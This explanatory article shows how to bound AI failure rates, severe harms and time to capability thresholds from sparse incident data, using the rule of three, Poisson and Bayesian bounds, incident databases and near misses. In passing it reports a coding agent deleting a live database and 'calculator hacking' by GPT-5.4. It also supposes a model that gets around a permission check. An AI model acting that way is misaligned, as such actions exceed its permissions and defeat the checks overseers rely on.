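# Conservative estimates of AI failure rates, severe harms and time to dangerous thresholds from limited data

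## What a few incidents can and cannot show

Conservative risk estimation turns limited evidence about a hazard into a number that, if wrong, probably errs on the safe side. Nuclear engineers, aircraft certifiers and toxicologists have long needed it because the failures that worry them most are rare, and they cannot wait for enough of them to happen to measure the rate directly. People who assess AI systems now have the same problem, often with shorter records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur many times in use.

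Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for customers using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The agent has completed 200,000 tasks, and the company has recorded no serious incident. Next year it plans to run 10 million more, fifty times as many. Before then, it wants to know how often the agent will fail, how bad the worst failures could be, and how long it has before some growing quantity, such as the agent's capability, passes the level that current safeguards can handle.

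How often incidents occur does not show how severe they can be. An insurer could see fewer claims per customer every year and still go bankrupt from a single one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is rising substantially faster. That is mildly good news about the number of incidents per use, but the paper states that the falling ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses.

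Estimates of the time to dangerous thresholds also rest on limited data, but the shortage is of long tasks and of models to measure rather than of incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. In METR's original dataset of March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) calls the confidence intervals on its updated estimates "still very wide". The updated set has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

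### Rates, distributions and bounds

An *incident* is an event that meets a stated definition of harm or failure, so that two people reading the same log would get the same count. A first definition could be "The agent deleted customer files that nobody had asked it to delete." *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it almost identically, as the opportunity for harm to occur. For the agent service, the exposure so far is 200,000 tasks.

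The *failure rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. If a service logged 4 incidents in 2 million tasks, its observed rate is 2 per million. This is only an estimate of the failure rate, since a service with the same failure rate could by chance have logged 2 incidents, or 7. An incident count can't be used to estimate the failure rate unless the exposure is also known. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about driverless cars, where crash counts are often treated as measures of risk. It adds that severe outcomes are so rare that showing a real difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

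A *distribution* describes how values spread out, or how probability spreads over the values a quantity might take. Suppose five incidents cost $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $13,000 and $980,000. The *mean* (the total divided by five) is $200,000, and the *median* (the middle value) is $4,000. Both are correct, but someone told only one would badly misjudge the other. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* notes that quantities that cannot fall below zero typically have distributions skewed to the right, with the mean above the median. Failure rates and losses are both quantities of this kind.

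A *quantile*, or percentile, is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. If 95 out of 100 incidents cost less than $50,000, then $50,000 is the 95th percentile of cost. Five incidents are too few to estimate a 95th percentile directly, so any estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

Two kinds of upper bound on an unknown rate look alike but mean different things. An *upper confidence bound* comes from a procedure with a known limit on how often it errs. Suppose the procedure gives a bound of 5 incidents per million tasks at the 95% level. If many assessors each applied it to fresh samples from the same system, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. *What are confidence intervals?*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains confidence levels through repeated sampling in this way. The guarantee applies to the procedure.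 As INL puts it, any one interval either contains the true value or does not.

An *upper credible bound* is a quantile of the probability distribution that an assessor holds for the rate after seeing the data. Someone who puts 95% probability on rates below 5 per million has a 95% upper credible bound of 5 per million. This is closer to what most decision makers think they are getting, but the assessor must start with a distribution for the rate before any data arrive. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of driverless cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) write that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings". They also warn that the Bayesian answer is highly sensitive to the starting distribution when the record contains few or no failures.

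### Ten known models and one unknown model

Suppose a firm runs ten models whose failure rates, known from long records, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20 incidents per million tasks. The mean is 5 and the median is 3. A second firm runs a single model with an unknown rate, and its assessor considers each of those ten values equally likely. The same distribution then describes both the variation among the first firm's models and the assessor's uncertainty about the second firm's model.

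Now suppose each firm runs 10 million tasks. The first runs a million on each model and can expect about 50 incidents, with modest random variation. The second firm's expected number is also 50, but its actual count will probably be far from that. If its model's true rate is 1 per million, it will see about 10 incidents, and if the rate is 20 per million, it will see about 200. The chance of the higher rate is one in ten, and this risk doesn't average out across tasks because all 10 million run at the same rate.

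The first firm faces *variability*, or real differences between systems, users or occasions. The second faces *parameter uncertainty*, or ignorance of a quantity that has one true value. More testing narrows the range of rates the second firm's model could have, but it doesn't reduce the spread between the first firm's models. The first firm can retire its worst model, but that changes the population rather than adding to what the firm knows about it.

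The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has worked with this distinction for decades. In an example from its *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011), people drink different amounts of water, and a survey can measure this variability. The risk model may use a single constant for how much of the lead in that water reaches the blood, and the uncertainty about that constant is large. EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability* explains that more or better data can reduce uncertainty but can only improve the description of variability. For variable exposures, EPA looks at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles as well as the mean or median, and asks for confidence limits on those percentiles where possible. These limits account for both the spread in the population and the small sample used to measure it.

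The agent service has both problems too. Its overall failure rate is unknown, and its tasks differ, since rescheduling a meeting offers fewer ways to do damage than editing a live database. Failure rates can also change over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. The rates often changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions, which makes the comparison less clear. An operator that treats its rate as fixed should check that assumption.

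### What 200,000 clean tasks leave open

The agent's true failure rate is almost certainly above zero, even though no failures have been observed. For each of six possible true rates, the table shows how likely the agent was to have no failures so far and how many incidents the company should expect next year. It assumes that every task has the same small chance of an incident, independent of the others.

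| True failure rate | Chance of no incident in 200,000 tasks | Expected incidents in the next 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 82% | 10 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 37% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 100 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.005% | 500 |

An agent that fails once in 200,000 tasks has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 200,000 tasks without a failure. The company therefore can't use a clean log of that length to distinguish this agent from one that fails a fiftieth as often, or once in 10 million tasks. It can all but rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate it can't rule out is about 1 in 67,000, which would mean about 150 incidents if the agent runs 10 million tasks next year.

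Even this reading assumes that if no incident was recorded, none occurred. Mengesha and colleagues list treating sparse or missing data as absence of harm among the persistent problems in AI incident monitoring. If the company learns of incidents only when customers complain, its count of zero leaves out any incident that no customer complained about.

How much a clean record shows also depends on how individual harmful events combine into a disaster. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where the harmful event is the agent's success. In one example, the task has four milestones, the evaluator starts the agent ten times from a prepared state at each one, and all forty runs fail. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent's chance of finishing the whole task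 is at most 1%. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failed runs support that claim for up to 169 attempts at a milestone, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only 10.

A test can also be large and still differ from real use. Before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues forecast its misbehaviour by having it answer real conversations from earlier traffic. For one behaviour, which they call calculator hacking, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. No confidence bound computed from the simulated conversations alone would have accounted for it.

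A developer can fix or plan for a known failure mode, but Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, observe that even arbitrarily long observation of real use may not reveal every failure mode. They therefore pursue the more modest goal of an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a failure of a kind not yet seen. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough.

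### What "conservative" means

An estimate is conservative if it errs in the safer direction with a stated probability. A 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is conservative because the procedure that produces it gives too low a number at most 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as avoiding excessive optimism, even if that means accepting some error towards pessimism. An overestimate may delay a useful product, whereas Jones and colleagues note that an underestimate gives developers a false sense of security.

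The stated probability limits how cautious an estimate can be. An estimate of one incident per task is never too low, but it is useless. Li and colleagues face the same problem when they bound the chance of an unseen failure. Without assumptions about how failures are distributed, the only valid bound that ignores the data is 1.

It is safer to overestimate a failure rate or the size of a loss, but to underestimate the time until a threshold is crossed. Suppose agents can now handle tasks of 8 hours and the safeguards hold up to 64 hours, three doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, agents will cross the threshold in 21 months. If the data also allow doubling times between 5 and 9 months, the crossing could come in anywhere from 15 to 27 months, and the conservative figure is 15. An assessor who uses the upper bound out of habit will take the 9-month doubling time and plan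 for 27 months instead.

Zhao and colleagues show that assumptions that are cautious for one quantity can be too optimistic for another, even when both concern the same failure rate. They took the starting distribution that gives the worst expected failure rate and used it to calculate confidence that the rate lies below a required bound, and the result was too optimistic. The expected rate was also too optimistic when they calculated it from the distribution that gives the lowest confidence. An assessor therefore has to identify the quantity the decision depends on before choosing cautious assumptions.

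### The order of work

The operator of the agent service first has to decide what counts as a serious incident and which tasks could have produced one. It can then use the counts of both to bound the failure rate, and ask whether earlier evidence, such as a previous version's record, justifies a lower figure. Next it has to choose a single number to use in the decision, such as a mean or an upper quantile. After that it can estimate timing and severity, which both require extrapolating beyond the data, to the date when a rising capability reaches a threshold and to harms worse than any on record. If the agent runs on a language model, the operator can also measure how close individual test queries come to producing a failure, and extrapolate from those measurements to the volume of real use. Each of these calculations relies on a statistical model that may be wrong, so the operator should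 test the model's assumptions before it sets a safety margin and writes down its claim.

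## Defining the incident and measuring the exposure

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a rise of 55%, but it doesn't follow that AI systems became 55% more dangerous. People also used AI more, and the press may have covered a larger share of what went wrong. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes three quantities:

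reported incidents = share reported × exposure × incidents per unit of exposure

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so growth in the count is the sum of growth in reporting, exposure and the failure rate. The count alone isn't enough to separate them. For instance, if the share of incidents reported stayed the same and AI use doubled, a 55% rise in the count would mean that incidents per use fell by 22%.

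In the US, for example, operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so the share reported should be fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues used 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, a rise of 0.64 in natural logarithms, while miles more than tripled, a rise of 1.19. If reporting did not change, the logarithm of the crash rate changed by 0.64 − 1.19 = −0.55, which means the rate fell by about 42%, from around 9.4 to around 5.4 reported crashes per million miles.

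The 2025 mileage is the weak part of this calculation. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the 68% estimate, the 2025 rate would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and using only the 49% estimate, it would be about 4.4. The rate falls in both cases, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

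### Writing the question down

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises people who collect incidents to be specific about the type. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) lists the main types as accidents, attacks on AI systems, and deliberate misuse. A combined total has no single exposure to divide by, because an agent's opportunities to delete a file are unrelated to a fraudster's opportunities to fake a video.

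Mengesha and colleagues define the incident with a template they call SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). For the agent service, the question could be: "Among tasks customers give the agent (subject) in which it can change or delete their data (opportunity), how many end with the loss of data nobody asked it to delete (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe)?"

Counting opportunities rather than total tasks matters when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the agent could change or delete data in only 50,000 of its 200,000 tasks. Zero incidents in 50,000 opportunities leaves open a failure rate of up to about 1 in 17,000 per opportunity, at the same 95% confidence level. If the mix stays the same next year, the agent will be able to change or delete data in 2.5 million of its 10 million tasks, and the highest expected number of incidents that the operator can't rule out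 is still 150. But if customers start to trust the agent with more, and half of next year's tasks let it change their data, that number doubles to 300. An operator that counted only total tasks would still calculate 150.

### From two estimates to a trajectory

The next step in the framework is to estimate harm and exposure for two consecutive periods, and to grade the evidence for each:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as official crash filings.
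- Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a survey and a company's usage figures.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts, where no public source supports even a rough figure.
- Tier 4 is abstention. It applies when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when the experts can't agree.

The overall confidence is that of the weaker estimate. Excellent crash data combined with guessed mileage gives a guessed crash rate.

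Each estimate also gets an uncertainty factor, *u*. If the estimate is 1,000 and *u* is 2, the analyst considers it 95% likely that the true value lies between 500 and 2,000. The framework treats the quantity as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of ln(*u*)/1.96. This suits quantities that can't be negative and whose estimates may be off by a multiple. The analyst chooses *u* by judgement, and the framework has no error model to check that choice.

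The simulation then draws values for the four quantities thousands of times and sorts each draw into a trajectory. A trajectory is "escalating" when harm per exposure rises while exposure rises or holds steady, and "mitigating" when harm per exposure falls or holds steady while exposure rises. If exposure falls, the trajectory is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls. A draw counts as "unclassifiable" if either trend is smaller than about 5%. A further adjustment moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend varies across draws.

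Mengesha and colleagues abstained from classifying AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Large firms rarely report failed attacks, so exposure was unknown too.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study concerns conversations in which US users sought support from AI chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, had the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

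They began by having a language model search the AI Incident Database. For 2024 it found 2 matching entries, each about one person's suicide, which gave a harm count of 2. For 2025 it found 12 entries and put the harm count at between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken literally, these counts mean that harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year. Six of the 12 entries described individual cases, three described safety tests that had drawn harmful replies from chatbots, and three were composite stories about a general pattern. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the increase. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

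A similar search of a second database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The databases could therefore supply only a minimum, and the main estimate came from Tier 2 evidence. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published tests of its models on difficult conversations of this kind to estimate the share of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that the 0.15% rate and these response rates held for every chatbot, and applied them to the estimated number of US users, which rose from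 about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the final classification was "mitigating", with medium confidence. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. On the same assumptions, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 84%. The weight for "mitigating" is lower than this probability mainly because of the adjustment for draws that differ in direction.

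I would put less trust in the table than these weights suggest.

The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so an error in the number of conversations largely cancels out of the rate of harm per conversation. The fall in that rate from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on the response shares, which come from one company's tests on conversations chosen to be challenging. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. The estimated fall in the rate is too large if other companies' chatbots improved less than OpenAI's.

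### What the public databases collect

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide whether each describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them. The reading habits of a small group therefore shape the record. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the entries as "public incidents", meaning incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

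The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated and much larger, with about 19,500 entries by early December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could occur. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025.

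Neither total is an exact count of harmful events. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted the OECD monitor, more than a third of its entries were hazards. One hazard from December 2026 is a plan to launch a data centre into orbit. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Two entries from 1 December 2026 appear to cover the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them also covers a test on a simulated network in the UK. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries, so differences between counts from before and after that date may partly reflect the change of method.

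The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but a longer delay. Its *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the gap between an incident and the first published report of it, and editors may take much longer to find that report. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents that the database added between February and April 2026. Of these, 33 happened in 2025 and 14 happened earlier, the oldest in 2017. Any count of 2025 incidents taken from the database at the end of January 2026 was therefore at least 33 too low. Mengesha and colleagues' search tool starts counting three months after a period ends, which helps with recent news but not with cases that surface years later.

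Atherton found some of the older cases by searching news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe. These additions made the database more complete, but they also raised the count without any change in how often AI causes harm. Both databases are still more likely to include sudden, dramatic events with English-language coverage than slow or diffuse harm, such as a credit model that penalises certain postcodes.

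The mix of incidents has changed as well. According to MIT's classification of the AI Incident Database, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Atherton classified 22 of the 109 new incidents as scams using synthetic media and only seven as failures of agents and workflow software. In one of the seven, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. Growth in the total therefore has little bearing on the agent service, and a forecast of next year's count also depends on trends in fraud and press coverage.

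Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news removes some of the effect of press attention. As of January 2026, the number of incidents was rising, but their share of all the AI-related events that the OECD monitor detected had stayed stable. By December, the OECD said the share had fallen. This suggests that much of the growth in incidents reflects growth in AI news, but news events are a poor measure of exposure. If AI use grows faster than news about it, the failure rate could be falling even while the share is stable. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

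### Correcting for missed incidents

A reporting bias that stays constant cancels out when an analyst compares two years. But the operator of the agent service needs to know how many incidents to expect as well as whether the rate is falling, and the bias remains in any estimate of that number.

Suppose the operator detects a share *d* of its serious incidents. A bound calculated from the log then applies only to the rate of detected incidents, which is *d* times the true failure rate. Dividing the bound by *d* gives a bound on the true rate. If *d* is 0.5, the agent service's bound doubles from 1 in 67,000 to about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, the service would have about 300 incidents next year instead of 150. The operator has to correct the bound rather than the count, because the log shows zero incidents and dividing zero by *d* leaves it at zero.

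Detection rates can be much lower than that. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only around 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints. If the agent's customers were equally unlikely to complain, and the operator had no other way to find incidents, the bound would be about 1 in 3,200, or about 3,100 incidents next year. For an incident to reach a public database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each of these six steps kept 80% of incidents, only 26% would reach the database.

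An operator can measure *d* by planting test incidents and seeing how many its monitoring catches. If it plants 20 and catches 10, the estimate is 0.5, but with so few trials the 95% lower bound on *d* is only about 0.3. Dividing the upper bound on the detected failure rate by 0.3 gives a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000, or roughly 500 incidents next year. The two bounds could each be wrong 5% of the time, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence rather than 95%. The planted incidents also need to be as hard to spot as real ones.

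An operator can also estimate the total number of incidents, including those it missed, by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose customer complaints reveal 20 minor incidents, a log review reveals 15, and 10 appear in both. The complaints caught two-thirds of the incidents in the review, which suggests that the 20 they revealed are about two-thirds of the total, or 30 incidents in all. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same conspicuous cases, so it isn't conservative unless the operator has reason to think the methods are independent. The method also requires some incidents to count, and the detection rate for minor incidents may differ from the rate for serious ones.

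### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI agent tries to delete a live database and a permission check blocks it. Near misses are usually more common than harms, so they can provide data when the incident log is empty. The AI Incident Database includes some. In one, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert nearly led to a dialysis patient being given fluids that may have been unsuitable, but a clinician intervened.

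Near misses can support an estimate of the failure rate only if the ratio of harms to near misses is stable. Suppose an earlier version of the agent, with the same safeguards, had 1,000 blocked deletions and 10 harmful ones. The current version has had 40 blocked deletions in 200,000 tasks. At the old ratio, the operator would expect 0.4 harmful deletions in those tasks, which is consistent with a clean log, and 20 in next year's 10 million tasks. Using 95% upper bounds for both the ratio and the near-miss rate gives an upper bound of about 44 harmful deletions next year, with at least 90% confidence. This is well below the upper bound of 150 from the clean log alone, but it covers only harmful deletions.

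Estimating harms from near misses is unreliable if the ratio between them has changed. A better permission check turns harms into near misses, so the old ratio would overstate the danger. A new model that finds ways around the check is more worrying, because near misses would fall while harms rose. An operator should therefore compare the ratio across versions and kinds of task before relying on it, and measure it again after any change to the model or its safeguards. Several near misses with the same cause also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Even when the ratio is unknown, a sudden rise in blocked deletions is a good reason to investigate.

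### Which incidents companies must report

Reporting laws could in principle supply the missing data, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that no one had yet widely implemented AI incident reporting. The table shows the main reporting duties that Mengesha and colleagues describe as of May 2026, and the older US rule on crashes.

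| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish |
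| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish |
| NHTSA crash reporting order | Specified manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles | Certain crashes | Yes |

The first row will not apply in practice for some time. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the EU Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting.

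Companies have a reason not to volunteer incident data, because a detailed written record of harm could become evidence against them in a product liability case (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Many instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. An agent service that isn't a frontier developer or a high-risk system may have no duty to report anything, and no competitor's figures to compare itself with. It then has to estimate its failure rate mainly from its own log, including complaints and bug reports that nobody filed as incidents.

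## Bounding a failure rate from zero or a few incidents

The operator of the agent service has seen no incidents in 200,000 tasks, so dividing incidents by tasks would give a failure rate of zero, which isn't a usable estimate. The operator can instead calculate how high the failure rate could be before seeing no incidents in that many tasks would become very unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same probability *p* of an incident, independent of the others. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tasks all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

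(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the agent service, the bound is 3/200,000, or 15 per million, which is the 1 in 67,000 or so from the earlier sections. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no incidents in 200,000 tasks would be less than 5%. At the bound, we would expect 150 incidents in next year's 10 million tasks.

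The 3 depends on the confidence level. At 99% it becomes 4.6, which allows 230 incidents next year, and at 50% it becomes 0.69, which allows 35. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A 50% bound is hardly conservative, because it can be too low half the time.

The bound of 150 applies to the expected number of incidents, so the actual number could exceed it by chance. If the agent's true failure rate were 15 per million tasks, the year's count would have a standard deviation of about 12, and a total of 170 would not be surprising.

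### One, two or three incidents

Once the log contains an incident, the operator needs the chance of seeing a small count as well as the chance of seeing none. If the expected number of incidents over some period is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* is

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With *k* = 0 the formula reduces to e⁻ᵐ, which equals 0.05 when *m* is 3.00, matching the rule of three. With one incident, the operator finds the *m* at which the chance of one incident or fewer is 5% by solving e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) = 0.05, which gives 4.74. Each further incident adds a term to the sum. The operator then divides *m* by the number of tasks to get the bound on the failure rate.

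| Incidents in 200,000 tasks | Multiplier | Observed rate per million | 95% upper bound per million | Incidents the bound allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 15.0 | 150 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 5 | 23.7 | 237 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 10 | 31.5 | 315 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 15 | 38.8 | 388 |

The multiplier for any count *k* is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(*k* + 1) degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The bound gets closer to the observed rate as incidents accumulate. It is 4.7 times the observed rate with one incident, 1.7 times with 10, and 1.2 times with 100.

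For a small number of tests, the exact binomial calculation is better than the Poisson one. If an agent passes 20 tests out of 20, solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. For 200,000 tasks, the binomial and Poisson bounds agree to four significant figures.

A more serious error is to use the normal distribution, or bell curve, for small counts. The usual formula puts the 95% upper bound at *k* + 1.645√*k*. With three incidents this gives a multiplier of 5.8 instead of 7.75. With no incidents it gives zero, which would mean that the agent never fails, even if it has completed only one task. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution to calculate how far driverless cars must drive. RAND's calculation for a record without failures uses the binomial distribution, so the criticism doesn't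 apply to it. For other records, Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures.

An operator that has an incident will usually fix the cause, and may then want to remove the incident from the count. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign after a failure could make the earlier data obsolete. If it does, the operator must also discard the incident-free tasks from before the fix. Suppose the agent had one incident in its first 180,000 tasks and has completed 20,000 since the fix without another. Counting only the tasks since the fix gives a bound of 3/20,000, or 150 per million. If the operator can justify assuming that the fix made nothing worse, it can keep the whole log, including the incident, and the bound is 23.7 per million. It can't drop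 the incident but keep all 200,000 tasks, which would give a bound of 15 per million.

### The same log with a prior

The confidence bound doesn't give the probability that the failure rate is below 15 per million. To get one, the operator has to start with a distribution for the rate, called a *prior*. The usual choice for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, because it makes the calculation easy. A gamma prior has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and works as if the assessor had already seen *a* incidents in *b* tasks. After *k* incidents in *n* tasks, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is also a gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n*. Its mean is

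(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*)

An assessor who wants the prior to have little influence sets *b* to zero, but still has to choose *a*. The uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, has *a* = 1. The Jeffreys prior, which has *a* = ½, gives more weight to low rates. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the assessor works with incidents per task or tasks per incident. The table adds a third prior, with *a* = 0.1, which gives even more weight to low rates.

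| Prior | Mean rate per million | 95% upper credible bound per million | Chance of no incident in the next 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (*a* = 1) | 5 | 15 | 2% |
| Jeffreys (*a* = 0.5) | 2.5 | 9.6 | 14% |
| *a* = 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 67% |

The last column comes from the predictive distribution, which averages over the posterior distribution of the failure rate. For a clean log, the probability that the next *m* tasks are also clean is (*n* / (*n* + *m*))ᵃ. Here that probability is (1/51)ᵃ, or 2% for the uniform prior.

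All three rows use the same 200,000 clean tasks, yet the three assessors expect 50, 25 and 5 incidents next year. With no incidents and *b* = 0, the mean is *a*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in the log and *a* comes entirely from the prior, so halving *a* halves the estimate. The choice of prior matters less after a few incidents. After three, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give means of 20 and 17.5 per million, and after ten they give 55 and 52.5.

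The credible bound from a uniform prior is almost the same as the confidence bound from the rule of three. When Zhao and colleagues applied both methods to driverless cars, the results never differed by more than one mile. So anyone who reads the rule of three as "a 95% probability that the rate is below 15 per million" has in effect assumed a uniform prior.

That prior is pessimistic. Applied to every possible failure probability from 0 to 1, it makes the agent nine times as likely to fail on more than a tenth of its tasks as on less than a tenth. No operator that believed this would have launched the service. Zhao and colleagues note that some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior, which is less pessimistic but doesn't describe what the operator knows either. They recommend stating only the beliefs an assessor can defend and using the worst prior that fits them, which the next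 section explains.

### How long a clean record has to be

The rule of three also gives the number of tasks needed to support a claim. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*, an operator needs 3/*p* tasks without an incident. For the agent service, a claim of at most 10 expected incidents next year, or 1 per million tasks, would require 3 million tasks without an incident, fifteen times as many as it has. A claim of at most one expected incident would require 30 million, three times next year's workload, or 47 million if one incident occurred among them.

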